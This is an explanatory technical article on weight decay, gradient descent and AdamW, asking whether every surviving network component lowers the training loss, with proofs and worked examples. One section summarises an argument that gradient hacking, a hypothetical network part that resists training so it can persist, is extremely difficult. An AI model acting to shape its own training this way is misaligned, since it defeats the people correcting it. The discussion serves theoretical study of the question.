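# Does weight decay ensure that every surviving part of a neural network lowers the training loss?

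## Training loss, weight decay and network components

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, most of them called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the training loss, which is the network's average error on a set of example data. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks often find structures such as a neuron that responds to pictures of cats, or one that becomes active just before a language model writes French. Can they assume that such a structure exists because it lowers the training loss?

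Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, warns against the assumption. Her example, in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), comes from networks that classify images. Single neurons in these networks often respond strongly to one class of image and to little else, and it is tempting to conclude that the network needs them to make good predictions. Yet when experimenters intervene during training and keep such neurons from forming, performance improves. The neurons may be left over from an early stage of training, or may even hold the model back. (Performance is a looser notion than training loss, and the two can come apart.)

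An opposing argument is based on weight decay, a very common training practice that shrinks every weight a little at each step. If a part of the network keeps its size despite this, something must be counteracting the shrinkage, and according to the argument, only the loss can do that near the end of training. Whether this is right depends on exactly how some terms are defined.

### Gradient descent and weight decay

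Write w for the list of all the network's weights and L(w) for the training loss. If D is the dataset and ℓᵢ(w) is the error on example i, then

L(w) = (1/|D|) Σ ℓᵢ(w).

For a language model, ℓᵢ is large when the network gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next.

The gradient g = ∇L(w) is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases and all the others stay where they are. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way against its own entry:

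w ← w − ηg,

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Computing g over the whole dataset at every step would be slow, so in practice each step uses a small random sample, a minibatch, and the method then goes by the name of stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, split the minibatch gradient into the true gradient plus noise that averages to zero. Because of the noise, the weights keep jittering even where the true gradient vanishes. A stationary point is therefore a setting of the weights at which the *average* update is zero; individual updates need not be.

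There are two standard recipes for keeping weights small. An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength; the total is the regularized loss. Weight decay leaves the loss alone and multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ) at each step. For plain gradient descent the two coincide, as two lines show:

gradient of the regularized loss: ∇[L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²] = g + λw

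the resulting step: w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, state this as a well-known fact but caution that changing the learning rate while keeping the L2 coefficient fixed also changes the decay rate. They define the decay rate as the fraction of each weight lost per step, which is ηλ in the notation used here.

With weight decay, the average update is zero where g = −λw instead of where g = 0. Here g is the average gradient of the training loss, λ is the decay coefficient and w is the weight vector. When training settles at such a point, the training loss still has a slope along every weight that isn't exactly zero.

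### Adam and AdamW

Few large language models train with plain gradient descent. The usual choice is Adam or a close relative; *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts it among the most commonly used adaptive optimizers in deep learning. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

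v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The terms m̂ and v̂ correct for both averages starting at zero. At step t, m̂ is m divided by 1 − β₁ᵗ, and v̂ is v divided by 1 − β₂ᵗ. The suggested defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m reflects roughly the last ten gradients and v roughly the last thousand. The constant ε (10⁻⁸) prevents division by zero.

Dividing by √v̂ removes the scale of the gradient. If every gradient were 100 times larger, m̂ and √v̂ would both be 100 times larger, and the step would be the same. The size of the step depends instead on how consistent the gradient is. A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign and size moves by about η per step, however small the gradient is, while a weight whose gradient keeps flipping sign hardly moves.

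Adding an L2 penalty to Adam means feeding g + λw into both averages in place of g. The penalty then turns up in the numerator and the denominator of the step, as Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2021), in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, observe, and Adam rescales it along with everything else. Weights with large typical gradients end up with less shrinkage than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that this is more than a matter of choosing λ well: for an optimizer that rescales the gradient differently for different weights, no L2 coefficient reproduces weight decay. Their alternative, AdamW, keeps the gradient of the loss inside the rescaling and applies the decay outside it:

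w ← w − η · ( m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λw )

In AdamW, weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as a typical value for language models. At a learning rate of 0.0003, that takes 0.003% off each weight per step, which is small but adds up over a long training run. The decay balances the rescaled gradient, which complicates any argument that assumes it balances the plain gradient.

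### Components and their contributions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, uses "component" for any unit of analysis, including neurons, attention heads (the parts of a language model that carry information from one word position to another), circuits, and features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something a person can recognise. Weight decay acts on parameters, and it shrinks a pattern of activity only through the parameters that produce it. A component C will therefore mean a chosen subset of the network's own parameters, written w_C, such as the weights of one neuron or one attention head. This definition can include parameters that weight decay does not act on, since many networks exempt some. Kosson and colleagues call it common and good practice to decay the weight vectors but not the biases, the constants that neurons add to their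 inputs.

How much does a component do for the loss? One way to find out is to turn it up slightly. Multiply every weight in C by 1 + s, with s tiny, and the loss changes at the rate w_C · g_C, the sum over C of each weight times its gradient. The marginal contribution of C is this quantity with the sign reversed:

marginal contribution = −w_C · g_C

It is positive when making the component slightly stronger would lower the loss. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) derive the same sum differently in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*. They place a gate, a multiplier fixed at 1, after a neuron and show that the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate equals the sum of weight times gradient over the neuron's parameters. They square the result because their aim is to rank neurons for deletion. Squaring removes the sign, which is needed to answer the question here.

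The other way is to take the component out. The removal effect is the change in training loss when w_C becomes zero and every other weight stays as it is. A standard expansion, given for instance in *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025), connects the two measures:

removal effect ≈ −w_C · g_C + ½ w_Cᵀ H_C w_C

Here H_C is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights in C, which describes how the loss curves. The first term is the marginal contribution. The pruning paper drops this term on the grounds that the gradient of a trained network is close to zero. That simplification is reasonable for ranking neurons, but the dispute is about the dropped term, which is small and nonzero under weight decay.

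Shrinking a component slightly and removing it entirely can have opposite effects on the loss. As the component shrinks to zero, the loss may rise at first and then fall below its starting value. Molchanov and colleagues report that trained networks contain neurons whose removal lowers the loss, and attribute this to minibatch noise and to saddle points, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others.

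The effects of removing components also do not add up. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) considers a case in which two components can be removed together without changing the output, although neither can be removed alone. This would happen if their contributions were +5 and −5, which cancel. The marginal contributions of components that share no weights do add up exactly, because each is a sum over weights.

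### A worked example with one weight

Take a network with a single weight and the training loss L = ½(w − 1)². The loss is lowest at w = 1, and its gradient is w − 1. Let λ = 0.1. The average update is zero where

(w − 1) + 0.1w = 0, so w = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909.

With a learning rate of 0.1, each step changes w to 0.89w + 0.1. Starting from 0, the weight rises to 0.1, then 0.189, then 0.268, and gradually approaches 0.909. If it starts at 1, where the training loss is at its minimum, it falls to 0.99 on the first step and then continues down towards 0.909.

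At w = 0.909 the gradient is −0.0909, so the loss pulls the weight upward with a force of 0.0909, and decay pulls it down with an equal force, λw. The marginal contribution is 0.909 × 0.0909, or about 0.083. Setting w to zero raises the loss from 0.004 to 0.5, so the removal effect is 0.496, which is much larger. The slope term of the expansion gives 0.083 of this change, and the curvature term gives the other 0.413.

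Without decay, the weight settles at exactly 1, where its marginal contribution is zero and its removal effect is 0.5. So removing a weight can raise the loss even when its marginal contribution is zero. If decay stays on and the network has a second weight that doesn't affect the loss, nothing counteracts that weight's decay. It shrinks by 1% per step and is down to half its original size after 69 steps.

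### Direct effects and effects through later layers

In a real network, most components are several layers away from the output. They affect the output both directly and through later layers, which may amplify, transform or cancel their effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measure a layer's total effect by changing its output and letting everything downstream respond. They measure its direct effect by making the same change while holding all the other layers' outputs at their original values.

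One study tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. The researchers replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and recorded the change in the score of the model's preferred next word. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, later layers compensated for about 70% of the drop in score, partly because another attention layer increased its contribution and partly because some late layers that normally lower the score lowered it less.

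A component's gradient includes both its direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers. Suppose a component with weight a sends the signal ax to the output, and a later layer reads that signal and adds bax. The output is ax + bax, and its derivative with respect to a is x + bx, where x comes from the direct route and bx from the later layer. If b is −0.7, the later layer cancels 70% of the direct effect and the derivative falls to 0.3x. A component can therefore have a small gradient despite a clear direct effect, or a large gradient with no direct effect at all. Arguments based on gradients apply to a component's net effect, given the later layers as they are.

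Compensation by later layers also makes the effects of removal harder to interpret. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) notes that a deletion score is measured after the network has already compensated for part of the damage, so it can fall far below the component's importance in the intact network. The paper also distinguishes deleting weights, which alters every computation that uses them, from replacing activity on a single input, which is what McGrath and colleagues did. Their 70% figure is evidence that later layers compensate, but it does not measure removal effects in the sense used here.

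### Three views and four disputed points

One view holds that every component that survives weight decay near convergence lowers the training loss. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) gives the general intuition, that gradient descent adjusts each parameter by its own effect on the loss and "leaves no slack"; the weight decay version relies on the balance g = −λw. Saphra argues instead, in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, that networks keep vestiges, like the human tailbone, and side effects of training that are easy to mistake for working parts. Kosson and colleagues explain weight size differently, as settling where noisy updates and decay cancel on average, whether or not the loss has converged. Chou's *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) derives much the same steady size by assuming only that updates have become independent of the weights.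 The disagreement is about what happens along directions in which the loss is flat and in networks trained without weight decay, whether Adam's rescaling breaks the balance, and how much of the argument holds when training stops early.

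## The case that every surviving component lowers the loss

The argument from weight decay builds on a more general claim about gradient descent from researcher Beren Millidge's blog post *Gradient hacking extremely difficult* (2023). Gradient hacking is a hypothetical situation in which part of a network works against the training loss and influences training so that the part persists. Millidge thinks such a part probably could not last under ideal gradient descent. Most of the reasoning also applies to a part that raises the loss by accident, which is more relevant here.

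Gradient descent computes a derivative for every parameter that affects the loss and changes all of them in the same step, moving in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Each step uses only the current derivatives, so it doesn't take into account whether a parameter lowered the loss in the past or would lower it later. If one part of a network sends harmful signals to another, gradient descent adjusts the weights inside the harmful part, on its inputs and outputs, and in the part that receives the signals, and each adjustment reduces the harm. This is what Millidge means by "leaves no slack".

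Millidge contrasts this with genetic algorithms, which try random changes and keep those that help overall, so a harmful part can survive because it came with a helpful one. The version of the post Conjecture published adds that gradient descent prevents this because it sums the steepest-descent directions along every route to the loss.

Millidge grants several exceptions. Engineers usually clip gradients, which caps their size and so weakens the response to very large ones. Averaging over a minibatch can hide a part that raises the loss on some examples and lowers it on others. Where the loss is extremely flat, gradient descent is so slow that a harmful part might last for a whole training run. Some architectures also contain operations that block gradients altogether. The argument applies only when the model's outputs do not influence its training data, which excludes reinforcement learning.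 Millidge also reports failing to build a small counterexample by hand, but concedes that this may reflect a lack of creativity.

This argument has two gaps. Millidge describes gradient descent as stateless, but Adam carries running averages from one step to the next. The larger gap is that the argument doesn't rule out useless parts. If a part has no effect on the loss, its gradient is zero, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Weight decay, which Millidge's post does not mention, would shrink such a part. Adding weight decay makes the claim stronger, because idle parts disappear along with harmful ones, and most of the stronger claim follows from one line of algebra.

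### The balance identity

Suppose that training has reached a stationary point of the regularized loss. For the weights of a component C, this means

∇_C L + λw_C = 0.

Multiply each entry by the corresponding weight and add up over the component, which is the same as taking the inner product with w_C:

w_C · ∇_C L = −λ‖w_C‖².

This is the balance identity. The left side is the marginal contribution of C with its sign reversed, so the marginal contribution is λ‖w_C‖². This rate is positive unless every weight in C is zero, so making a surviving component slightly stronger always lowers the training loss.

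If λ is 0.1 and the squared weights of a component sum to 4, its marginal contribution is 0.4. Scaling the component up by 1% lowers the training loss by about 0.004 and raises the penalty by about the same amount, which is why training has stopped there.

The identity holds for any subset of the weights, including a single weight. Marginal contributions add up over components that share no weights, so a component with 2% of the network's total squared norm makes 2% of the total marginal contribution. But parameters exempt from decay have zero gradient at a stationary point, so they contribute nothing at the margin, however large they are.

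Like any statement about gradients, the identity concerns a component's net effect, which includes what later layers do with its output. An attention head might directly lower the score of the correct next word and still have a positive marginal contribution, if the effect of its output through later layers more than compensates.

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, prove that gradient descent approaches this kind of balance if the regularized loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient does not change too abruptly, and the learning rate is small enough for that degree of smoothness. Each step then lowers the regularized loss by at least a fixed multiple of the squared length of its gradient. Because the regularized loss cannot fall below zero, the total of these decreases is finite, so the gradient must shrink towards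 zero. In the limit, λw = −∇L. The proof assumes that every step uses the whole dataset, and how close real training runs come to such a point is an empirical question.

They also show how weight decay shrinks leftovers of the random starting weights. Suppose a network has one hidden layer, only that layer's weights train, and an input is at right angles to every training input. The gradient of the loss never affects the hidden layer's response to that input, so the response comes entirely from the starting weights. Weight decay shrinks it by the fraction ηλ at every step. With a learning rate η of 1 and λ = 0.0001, less than 0.005% of it remains after 100,000 steps.

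Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori used these settings in an experiment with larger networks with two hidden layers. They trained two networks on tasks whose inputs were at right angles to each other, then added the two sets of weights. The sum can work only if each network does almost nothing on the other's inputs. The merged network worked well with enough weight decay, but had a much higher loss than the originals with too little.

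### From scaling a component to removing it

The balance identity concerns a very small change, and most people who ask whether a component is useful have a large one in mind: what would happen if it were gone? Write L(s) for the training loss when every weight in C is multiplied by s and the rest of the network stays as it is. The trained network has s = 1, and removal means s = 0. In this notation the balance identity is

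L′(1) = −λ‖w_C‖²,

and the removal effect is L(0) − L(1). A slope at one point does not determine the height of a curve at another, so some further assumption is necessary.

One possibility is that L is convex in s, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. A convex curve lies on or above each of its tangent lines. The tangent at s = 1, followed back to s = 0, reaches the height L(1) + λ‖w_C‖², so

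L(0) − L(1) ≥ λ‖w_C‖².

Removing a component raises the training loss by at least its marginal contribution if the network's output depends linearly on the component's weights and the loss is convex in the output. Squared error and the usual loss for language models are both convex in the output. The output depends linearly on the weights of a final linear layer, but generally not on those of a neuron or attention head in the middle of a deep network, because later layers transform its output nonlinearly.

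A different assumption avoids convexity altogether. Let J(s) be the regularized loss along the same line, leaving out the penalty on the rest of the network, which doesn't change:

J(s) = L(s) + (λ/2)s²‖w_C‖².

Suppose that J(1) ≤ J(0), so that the network with the component has a regularized loss no higher than the network without it. The penalty on C disappears when s = 0, and rearranging gives

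L(0) − L(1) ≥ (λ/2)‖w_C‖².

The component adds (λ/2)‖w_C‖² to the penalty, so it must lower the training loss by at least that much to be worth keeping. At a global minimum of the regularized loss, every component and every group of components meets this condition, because no other setting of the weights has a lower regularized loss. At other stationary points, the condition may not hold.

If neither assumption holds, removal can lower the training loss. Suppose that the regularized loss has the slope

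J′(s) = 0.24 · s(s − ¾)(s − 1),

and that λ‖w_C‖² = 0.01. The slope is zero at s = 1, where J has a local minimum, and again at s = ¾ and s = 0. The table gives both losses relative to their values with the component removed.

| Scale s | Regularized loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| 0.75 | 0.0105 | 0.0077 |
| 0.5 | 0.0088 | 0.0075 |
| 0.25 | 0.0037 | 0.0034 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

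At s = 1 the balance identity holds, with L′(1) = −0.01, so strengthening the component slightly lowers the training loss and weakening it slightly raises it. Yet removing the component (s = 0) lowers the training loss by 0.005. The regularized loss has a small hump between s = 0 and s = 1 that peaks at s = ¾. A component that starts above ¾ settles at 1, and one that starts below ¾ decays to 0. The curve could have this shape if later layers are tuned to the component's full-strength output, so that a half-strength signal disrupts them more than no signal would.

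The example is artificial, but it shows that knowing a network is at a stationary point, or even a local minimum, isn't enough to tell whether removing a component would raise the loss. The local claim about scaling and the larger claim about removal therefore need separate evidence.

### Neurons in a two-layer ReLU network

In a network with one hidden layer it is possible to go further. Take hidden neurons that apply the ReLU function, which passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neuron k has a list of input weights v_k and a single output weight a_k. With n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and squared loss,

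f(x) = Σₖ aₖ · ReLU(vₖ · x)

L = (1/2n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

Machine learning researchers call this a two-layer network because it has two layers of weights. The component is one neuron with all its input and output weights.

Write eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ for the residual, the error that remains on example i. For one neuron, drop the subscript k, let r be the length of its input weight vector v, and let u = v/r be its direction. The correlation between the neuron and the residual, in unit direction, is

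q = (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ · ReLU(u · xᵢ).

It is negative if the network's output is on balance too low on the inputs to which the neuron responds, and positive if the output is too high. Since the neuron contributes a · r · ReLU(u · x) to the output, the derivative of L is rq with respect to a and aq with respect to r. At a stationary point these balance the decay:

rq = −λa and aq = −λr.

Multiply the first equation by a and the second by r. The left sides are now the same, so a² = r², and the output weight has the same size as the input weight vector. Putting this back into either equation gives

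q = −λ if a is positive, and q = +λ if a is negative.

Every live neuron, meaning one whose weights are not all zero, therefore has a correlation with the residual of exactly λ in size. A neuron with a positive output weight survives only if the network's output is still too low in that neuron's direction, by enough to give a correlation of this size. If the error in that direction were smaller, the loss gradient would be too weak to balance the decay.

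In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive the same equations for networks with a single input number and follow them through training under gradient flow, an idealization of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. (Their loss lacks the factor ½, so their threshold is λ/2.) The difference between a² and r² then shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), whatever the data. If a neuron responds to none of the training inputs, the loss gradient for its parameters is zero, and its contribution to the output on any other input shrinks at the same rate.

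In one run by Xu and colleagues, 200 neurons learned a simple function from four data points. The loss reached its minimum at epoch 447, long before the weights became stationary. The neurons kept shrinking until about epoch 16,000, then slowly gathered into two groups, with the neurons in each group pointing in nearly the same direction. The correlation with the residual levelled off in this last stage, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the balance between the loss and the decay.

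The equality of input and output weights extends beyond this small network. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by a positive number α and dividing its output weights by α leaves the network's function, and therefore its training loss, unchanged. At a stationary point of the regularized loss, the sum of squared weights must then have zero slope in α, which happens only when the input and output norms are equal. For example, rescaling an input norm of 4 and an output norm of 1 so that both equal 2 reduces the sum of squares from 17 to 8. *PathProx* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2022) proves the corresponding result for minima of the regularized loss in any architecture that contains such neurons.

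Once the norms are equal, half the sum of their squares equals their product. Weight decay then acts on a neuron's overall strength much like the lasso, a statistical penalty known for setting many coefficients to exactly zero. This supports the idea that weak neurons disappear entirely. But Yang and colleagues also remark that ordinary gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds such sparse solutions in practice, so they propose another algorithm.

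Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori derive a related equality for whole layers. In a network with ReLU-like neurons and no biases, doubling the weights of any one layer doubles the output, so all layers have the same marginal contribution and, by the balance identity, the same norm. They also find that in a deep network with no nonlinearities and a single output, every hidden weight matrix at a stationary point has rank one. Each layer therefore passes on a single signal, with no spare capacity left from initialization.

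### One neuron and one data point

The smallest case has a single neuron and a single training example with x = 1 and y = 1. The network's output is av, where both weights are positive, and the residual is av − 1. The stationarity condition is av − 1 = −λ, so the output is

av = 1 − λ.

With λ = 0.1, the output is 0.9, each weight is about 0.949, and the training loss is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. Removing the neuron reduces the output to zero and raises the training loss to 0.5. The neuron's squared weights sum to 1.8, so its marginal contribution is 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18.

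Stronger decay leaves a weaker neuron. At λ = 0.5 its output is 0.5, the training loss is 0.125, and removing the neuron raises the loss by 0.375. The marginal contribution is 0.5, which is larger than the removal effect. The result for convex losses doesn't apply here, because the output is proportional to s² and L is not convex in s. The bound from comparing regularized losses is 0.25, half the marginal contribution, and it still holds. At λ = 1 or above, the equation has no solution with positive weights, and the weights decay to zero. The training loss is then 0.5. Keeping the neuron would lower it, but by less than the neuron's weights would add to the penalty.

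When λ is below 1, the point where a and v are both exactly zero is also stationary, because each weight's gradient is a multiple of the other weight. A network at a stationary point can therefore be missing a useful neuron. The claim under discussion covers only neurons that are present.

### Neurons that cancel each other

A pair of neurons that cancel each other out is a natural candidate for a component that survives without lowering the loss. Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, consider two neurons with the same input weights and opposite output weights, which together add nothing to the output. Ideally both would shrink to zero, but without weight decay no force shrinks them.

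With weight decay, two neurons with the same direction and output weights of opposite sign cannot both survive. Because they share a direction, they have the same correlation q with the residual. A positive output weight requires q = −λ and a negative one requires q = +λ, so both conditions can hold only if λ is zero. The same reasoning rules out partial cancellation, in which one of the two neurons is stronger.

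To see how the pair disappears, return to the example with one data point and λ = 0.1, and suppose that one neuron outputs 1.9 and the other −1.0. The total is 0.9, and the positive neuron is in balance. For the negative neuron, however, the loss and the decay both push towards zero. As it shrinks, the total rises above 0.9 and the positive neuron begins to shrink as well. At the end the positive neuron outputs 0.9 by itself. The training loss is the same as at the start, while the penalty has fallen from 0.29 to 0.09. (Two neurons with the same direction and the *same* sign can both survive, since their requirements agree.)

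Zhou and Ge prove a result of this kind for a full learning problem. A large two-layer network learns to imitate a smaller one, called the teacher, from random inputs. As the error goes to zero, each neuron in the large network either lines up with one of the teacher's neurons or vanishes. This closely fits the view that only useful parts survive. However, the proof is for an unusual training procedure. It takes one gradient step, adjusts the sizes of the neurons by solving a separate convex problem, and only then runs gradient descent on all the weights, halving λ from one stage to the next. They describe the convergence of ordinary training between its early and final stages as an open problem.

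### Removal at any stationary point of a two-layer network

Cancellation in a two-layer ReLU network is impossible more generally, for any group of neurons. Multiply all the input and output weights of the group by √c. The group's output is then multiplied by c, and because nothing nonlinear follows the hidden layer, the network's output depends linearly on c. The squared loss is therefore convex in c. Its slope at c = 1 is half of the slope in the balance identity, because a small percentage change in the weights produces twice that percentage change in c. Following the tangent back to c = 0 gives

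L(0) − L(1) ≥ (λ/2)‖w_C‖².

So at every stationary point of a two-layer ReLU network with squared loss, removing any live neuron or group of live neurons raises the training loss. The stationary point need not be a global minimum, and the regularized loss cannot have a hump like the one at s = ¾ in the earlier example. A group's outputs also cannot cancel exactly on the training data, because removing the group would then leave the loss unchanged, which contradicts the bound.

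Each neuron in a two-layer ReLU network has an activation pattern, the set of training examples to which it responds. With the patterns fixed and the norms balanced, minimizing the regularized loss becomes a convex problem, in which every local minimum is a global one. *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) proves that every stationary point of the original problem corresponds to a global optimum of a smaller convex problem that includes only some of the possible patterns. The theorem uses Clarke's definition of a stationary point, which also covers the kinks of the ReLU function, where it has no ordinary derivative. *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (2023) gives the same result, with weight decay appearing as a group lasso, a penalty that can set whole groups of weights to zero.

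A two-layer network at a stationary point has the lowest regularized loss possible with its current activation patterns, though other patterns might allow a lower one. Removing a neuron only sets some variables to zero in the problem restricted to the current patterns. The network already has the best solution to that problem, so removing a neuron cannot lower the regularized loss.

*Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) studies the case in which all the training inputs are at right angles to one another. A neuron's activation pattern then never changes during training, and the network can reach a global minimum only if two particular patterns are present from the start. There are 2ⁿ patterns for n examples, so a network of ordinary size will rarely have both. With 40 examples,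 none of them labelled zero, a network of 1,000 neurons misses the global minimum with probability above 99.9%, provided λ is not too large.

Boursier and colleagues also show that small starting weights can cause the same failure for a different reason. For one family of datasets, gradient flow with weak decay tends towards a network that behaves like a single neuron, even though neurons in two directions would give a lower regularized loss. This result holds for any network with two or more neurons.

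In both cases the surviving neurons lower the training loss, as the bound requires. But gradient descent can stop wherever the regularized loss has zero slope, even if better networks exist. When a wide network starts from small weights, there are usually better networks close to where it stops. Boursier and colleagues point out that giving small weights to neurons that have decayed to zero, and adjusting the others, could reduce the total squared norm without changing the error.

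Deeper networks have no comparable guarantee about removing a component. The argument with c requires the hidden layer to feed directly into a linear output, but in a network with dozens of layers, nearly every component feeds into further nonlinear ones. The only general reason to expect the comparison between J(1) and J(0) to hold is that training has found a global minimum. Since training often misses the global minimum in two-layer networks, it would be unwise to assume that it finds one in large language models. For a component in the middle of such a model, the balance identity establishes the effect of a small change in strength, but the effect of removing the component remains an open question.

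### Averages over the data and dependence on other components

The training loss is an average, so a component can satisfy the balance identity while raising the loss on most examples. Suppose that strengthening a neuron lowers the loss at a rate of 3 on 40% of the examples and raises it at a rate of 1 on the other 60%. On average, strengthening the neuron lowers the loss at a rate of 0.6, so it can survive. Someone who looked only at the larger group would conclude that the neuron is harmful, which is true only for those examples.

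The identity also holds with the rest of the network fixed. Suppose a network has two trainable weights, A and B, and two training examples. Its output is A on the first example and A + B on the second, and the targets are 3 and 1. With squared loss and λ = 0.1, the stationary point is at about A = 2.32 and B = −1.10. A fits the first example but makes the output on the second too high, and B removes most of the excess.

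| Weights present | Training loss |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.13 |
| A only | 0.55 |
| B only | 3.35 |
| Neither | 2.50 |

Removing B raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.55 when A is present, but lowers it from 3.35 to 2.50 when A is absent. B's only use is to correct a side effect of A. Every surviving component of a network could lower the loss given all the others, even if many of them are corrections like B that an engineer designing the network from scratch might not include.

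A lower training loss does not imply better performance on new data. Weights that memorize the answer to a single mislabelled example lower the training loss, and they will survive weight decay if they lower it enough to balance the decay. The class-selective neurons that Saphra describes could also lower the training loss while making the network worse at recognising new images.

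## Evidence from trained networks that costly weights are useful

The balance identity is a theorem about stationary points, so experiments can't refute it. They can test whether real training runs end close enough to a stationary point for the identity to matter, and whether the weights that a network keeps despite a large weight decay penalty do anything useful.

### Testing the balance layer by layer

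Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive a matrix version of the identity for a single layer. Let W be the layer's weight matrix and hᵢ the vector that enters the layer on training example i. Let ∇ₕℓᵢ be the gradient of that example's error with respect to hᵢ, counting only the effect that passes through W. At a stationary point of the regularized loss,

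WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ) hᵢᵀ.

The proof multiplies the stationarity condition, λW + ∇_W L = 0, on the left by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀ∇_W L is the average of (∇ₕℓᵢ)hᵢᵀ over the examples, and rearranging gives the formula. The formula applies to any matrix that the network uses only to multiply activation vectors.

Taking the trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, recovers the scalar identity. The trace of WᵀW is the sum of all the squared weights, ‖W‖². The trace of (∇ₕℓᵢ)hᵢᵀ is hᵢ · ∇ₕℓᵢ, the rate at which the error on example i changes as the layer's input grows in proportion. Scaling up the input has the same effect on Wh as scaling up W, so the average of these rates is W · ∇_W L. Therefore

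‖W‖² = −(1/λ) W · ∇_W L,

which is the balance identity with the whole layer as the component. Each diagonal entry also gives the identity for a smaller component, the weights that read from one particular input. The off-diagonal entries add something new, because they predict how much the weights reading from two different inputs overlap.

To test the formula, Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They used SGD with momentum, squared error and a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, and trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, until the loss on a minibatch was at most 0.001. They then computed both sides of the formula for every hidden layer and measured the correlation between their entries. At the end of training, the two sides were highly correlated in every layer, averaged over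 five runs. The formula generally matched better than two other published formulas for WᵀW that do not rely on stationarity.

In the first three layers of the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation stayed low for most epochs and then rose sharply to nearly 1. These networks therefore came close to balance only in the last part of a long training run.

A correlation does not measure scale. If the right side were twice the left in every entry, the correlation would still be 1, although the marginal contributions would be twice as large as the identity predicts. Large entries also dominate the correlation, so a few small weights could be far out of balance without changing it much. This matters because a leftover part of a network might well have small weights. The experiments are better evidence about the large weights, whose inputs do seem to lower the loss most at the margin.

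Boix-Adsera and colleagues also used the formula to learn features without a neural network. They took a kernel method, which predicts the label of a new example from its similarity to training examples, and repeatedly reweighted its inputs according to the right side of the formula. On a task where only two to four of the 50 inputs determined the label, the weight moved to those inputs. Across 120 tabular datasets, reweighting raised average accuracy from 83.7% to 85.2%. A condition that describes only where training stops is apparently enough to pick out useful inputs. The method also learned modular addition after a long delay, similar to the delay seen in neural networks.

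### Memorizing and generalizing circuits

Modular addition means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. With p = 113, for example, 100 + 50 gives 37. A small network trained on some of the possible pairs soon gets all of those pairs right but does badly on the rest. If training continues for much longer, it suddenly gets the rest right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The training loss is already close to zero during the delay, so weight decay has an unusually large effect on how the weights change.

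*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that two circuits compete in the network. One memorizes the training pairs, and the other, the generalizing circuit, performs the addition. Both produce logits, the scores that the network turns into probabilities for the possible answers. Once every training answer is right, larger logits still lower the loss by raising the probabilities of those answers, but they require larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient but is learned more slowly, the network memorizes first. Gradient descent can then lower the regularized loss by strengthening the generalizing circuit and letting the memorizing one shrink.

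Varma and colleagues reproduced grokking (delayed generalization) in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables of adjustable strength, one that memorized and one that generalized. The generalizing table was more efficient but slower to learn. When they made it less efficient than the memorizing table, it never took over, and when they made the two equally fast to learn, the delay disappeared.

Whether the less efficient circuit vanishes or only weakens depends on the network's depth. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c to the power κ. A circuit of output strength u therefore needs a squared norm of u^(2/κ)P², where P is its norm at strength 1. Suppose P is 1 for the generalizing circuit and 2 for the memorizing one, and their strengths must add up to 1.

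- With κ = 1, the cheapest split minimizes u_gen² + 4u_mem², and the memorizing circuit keeps 20% of the total strength.
- With κ = 2, the cheapest split minimizes u_gen + 4u_mem, and the memorizing circuit disappears.

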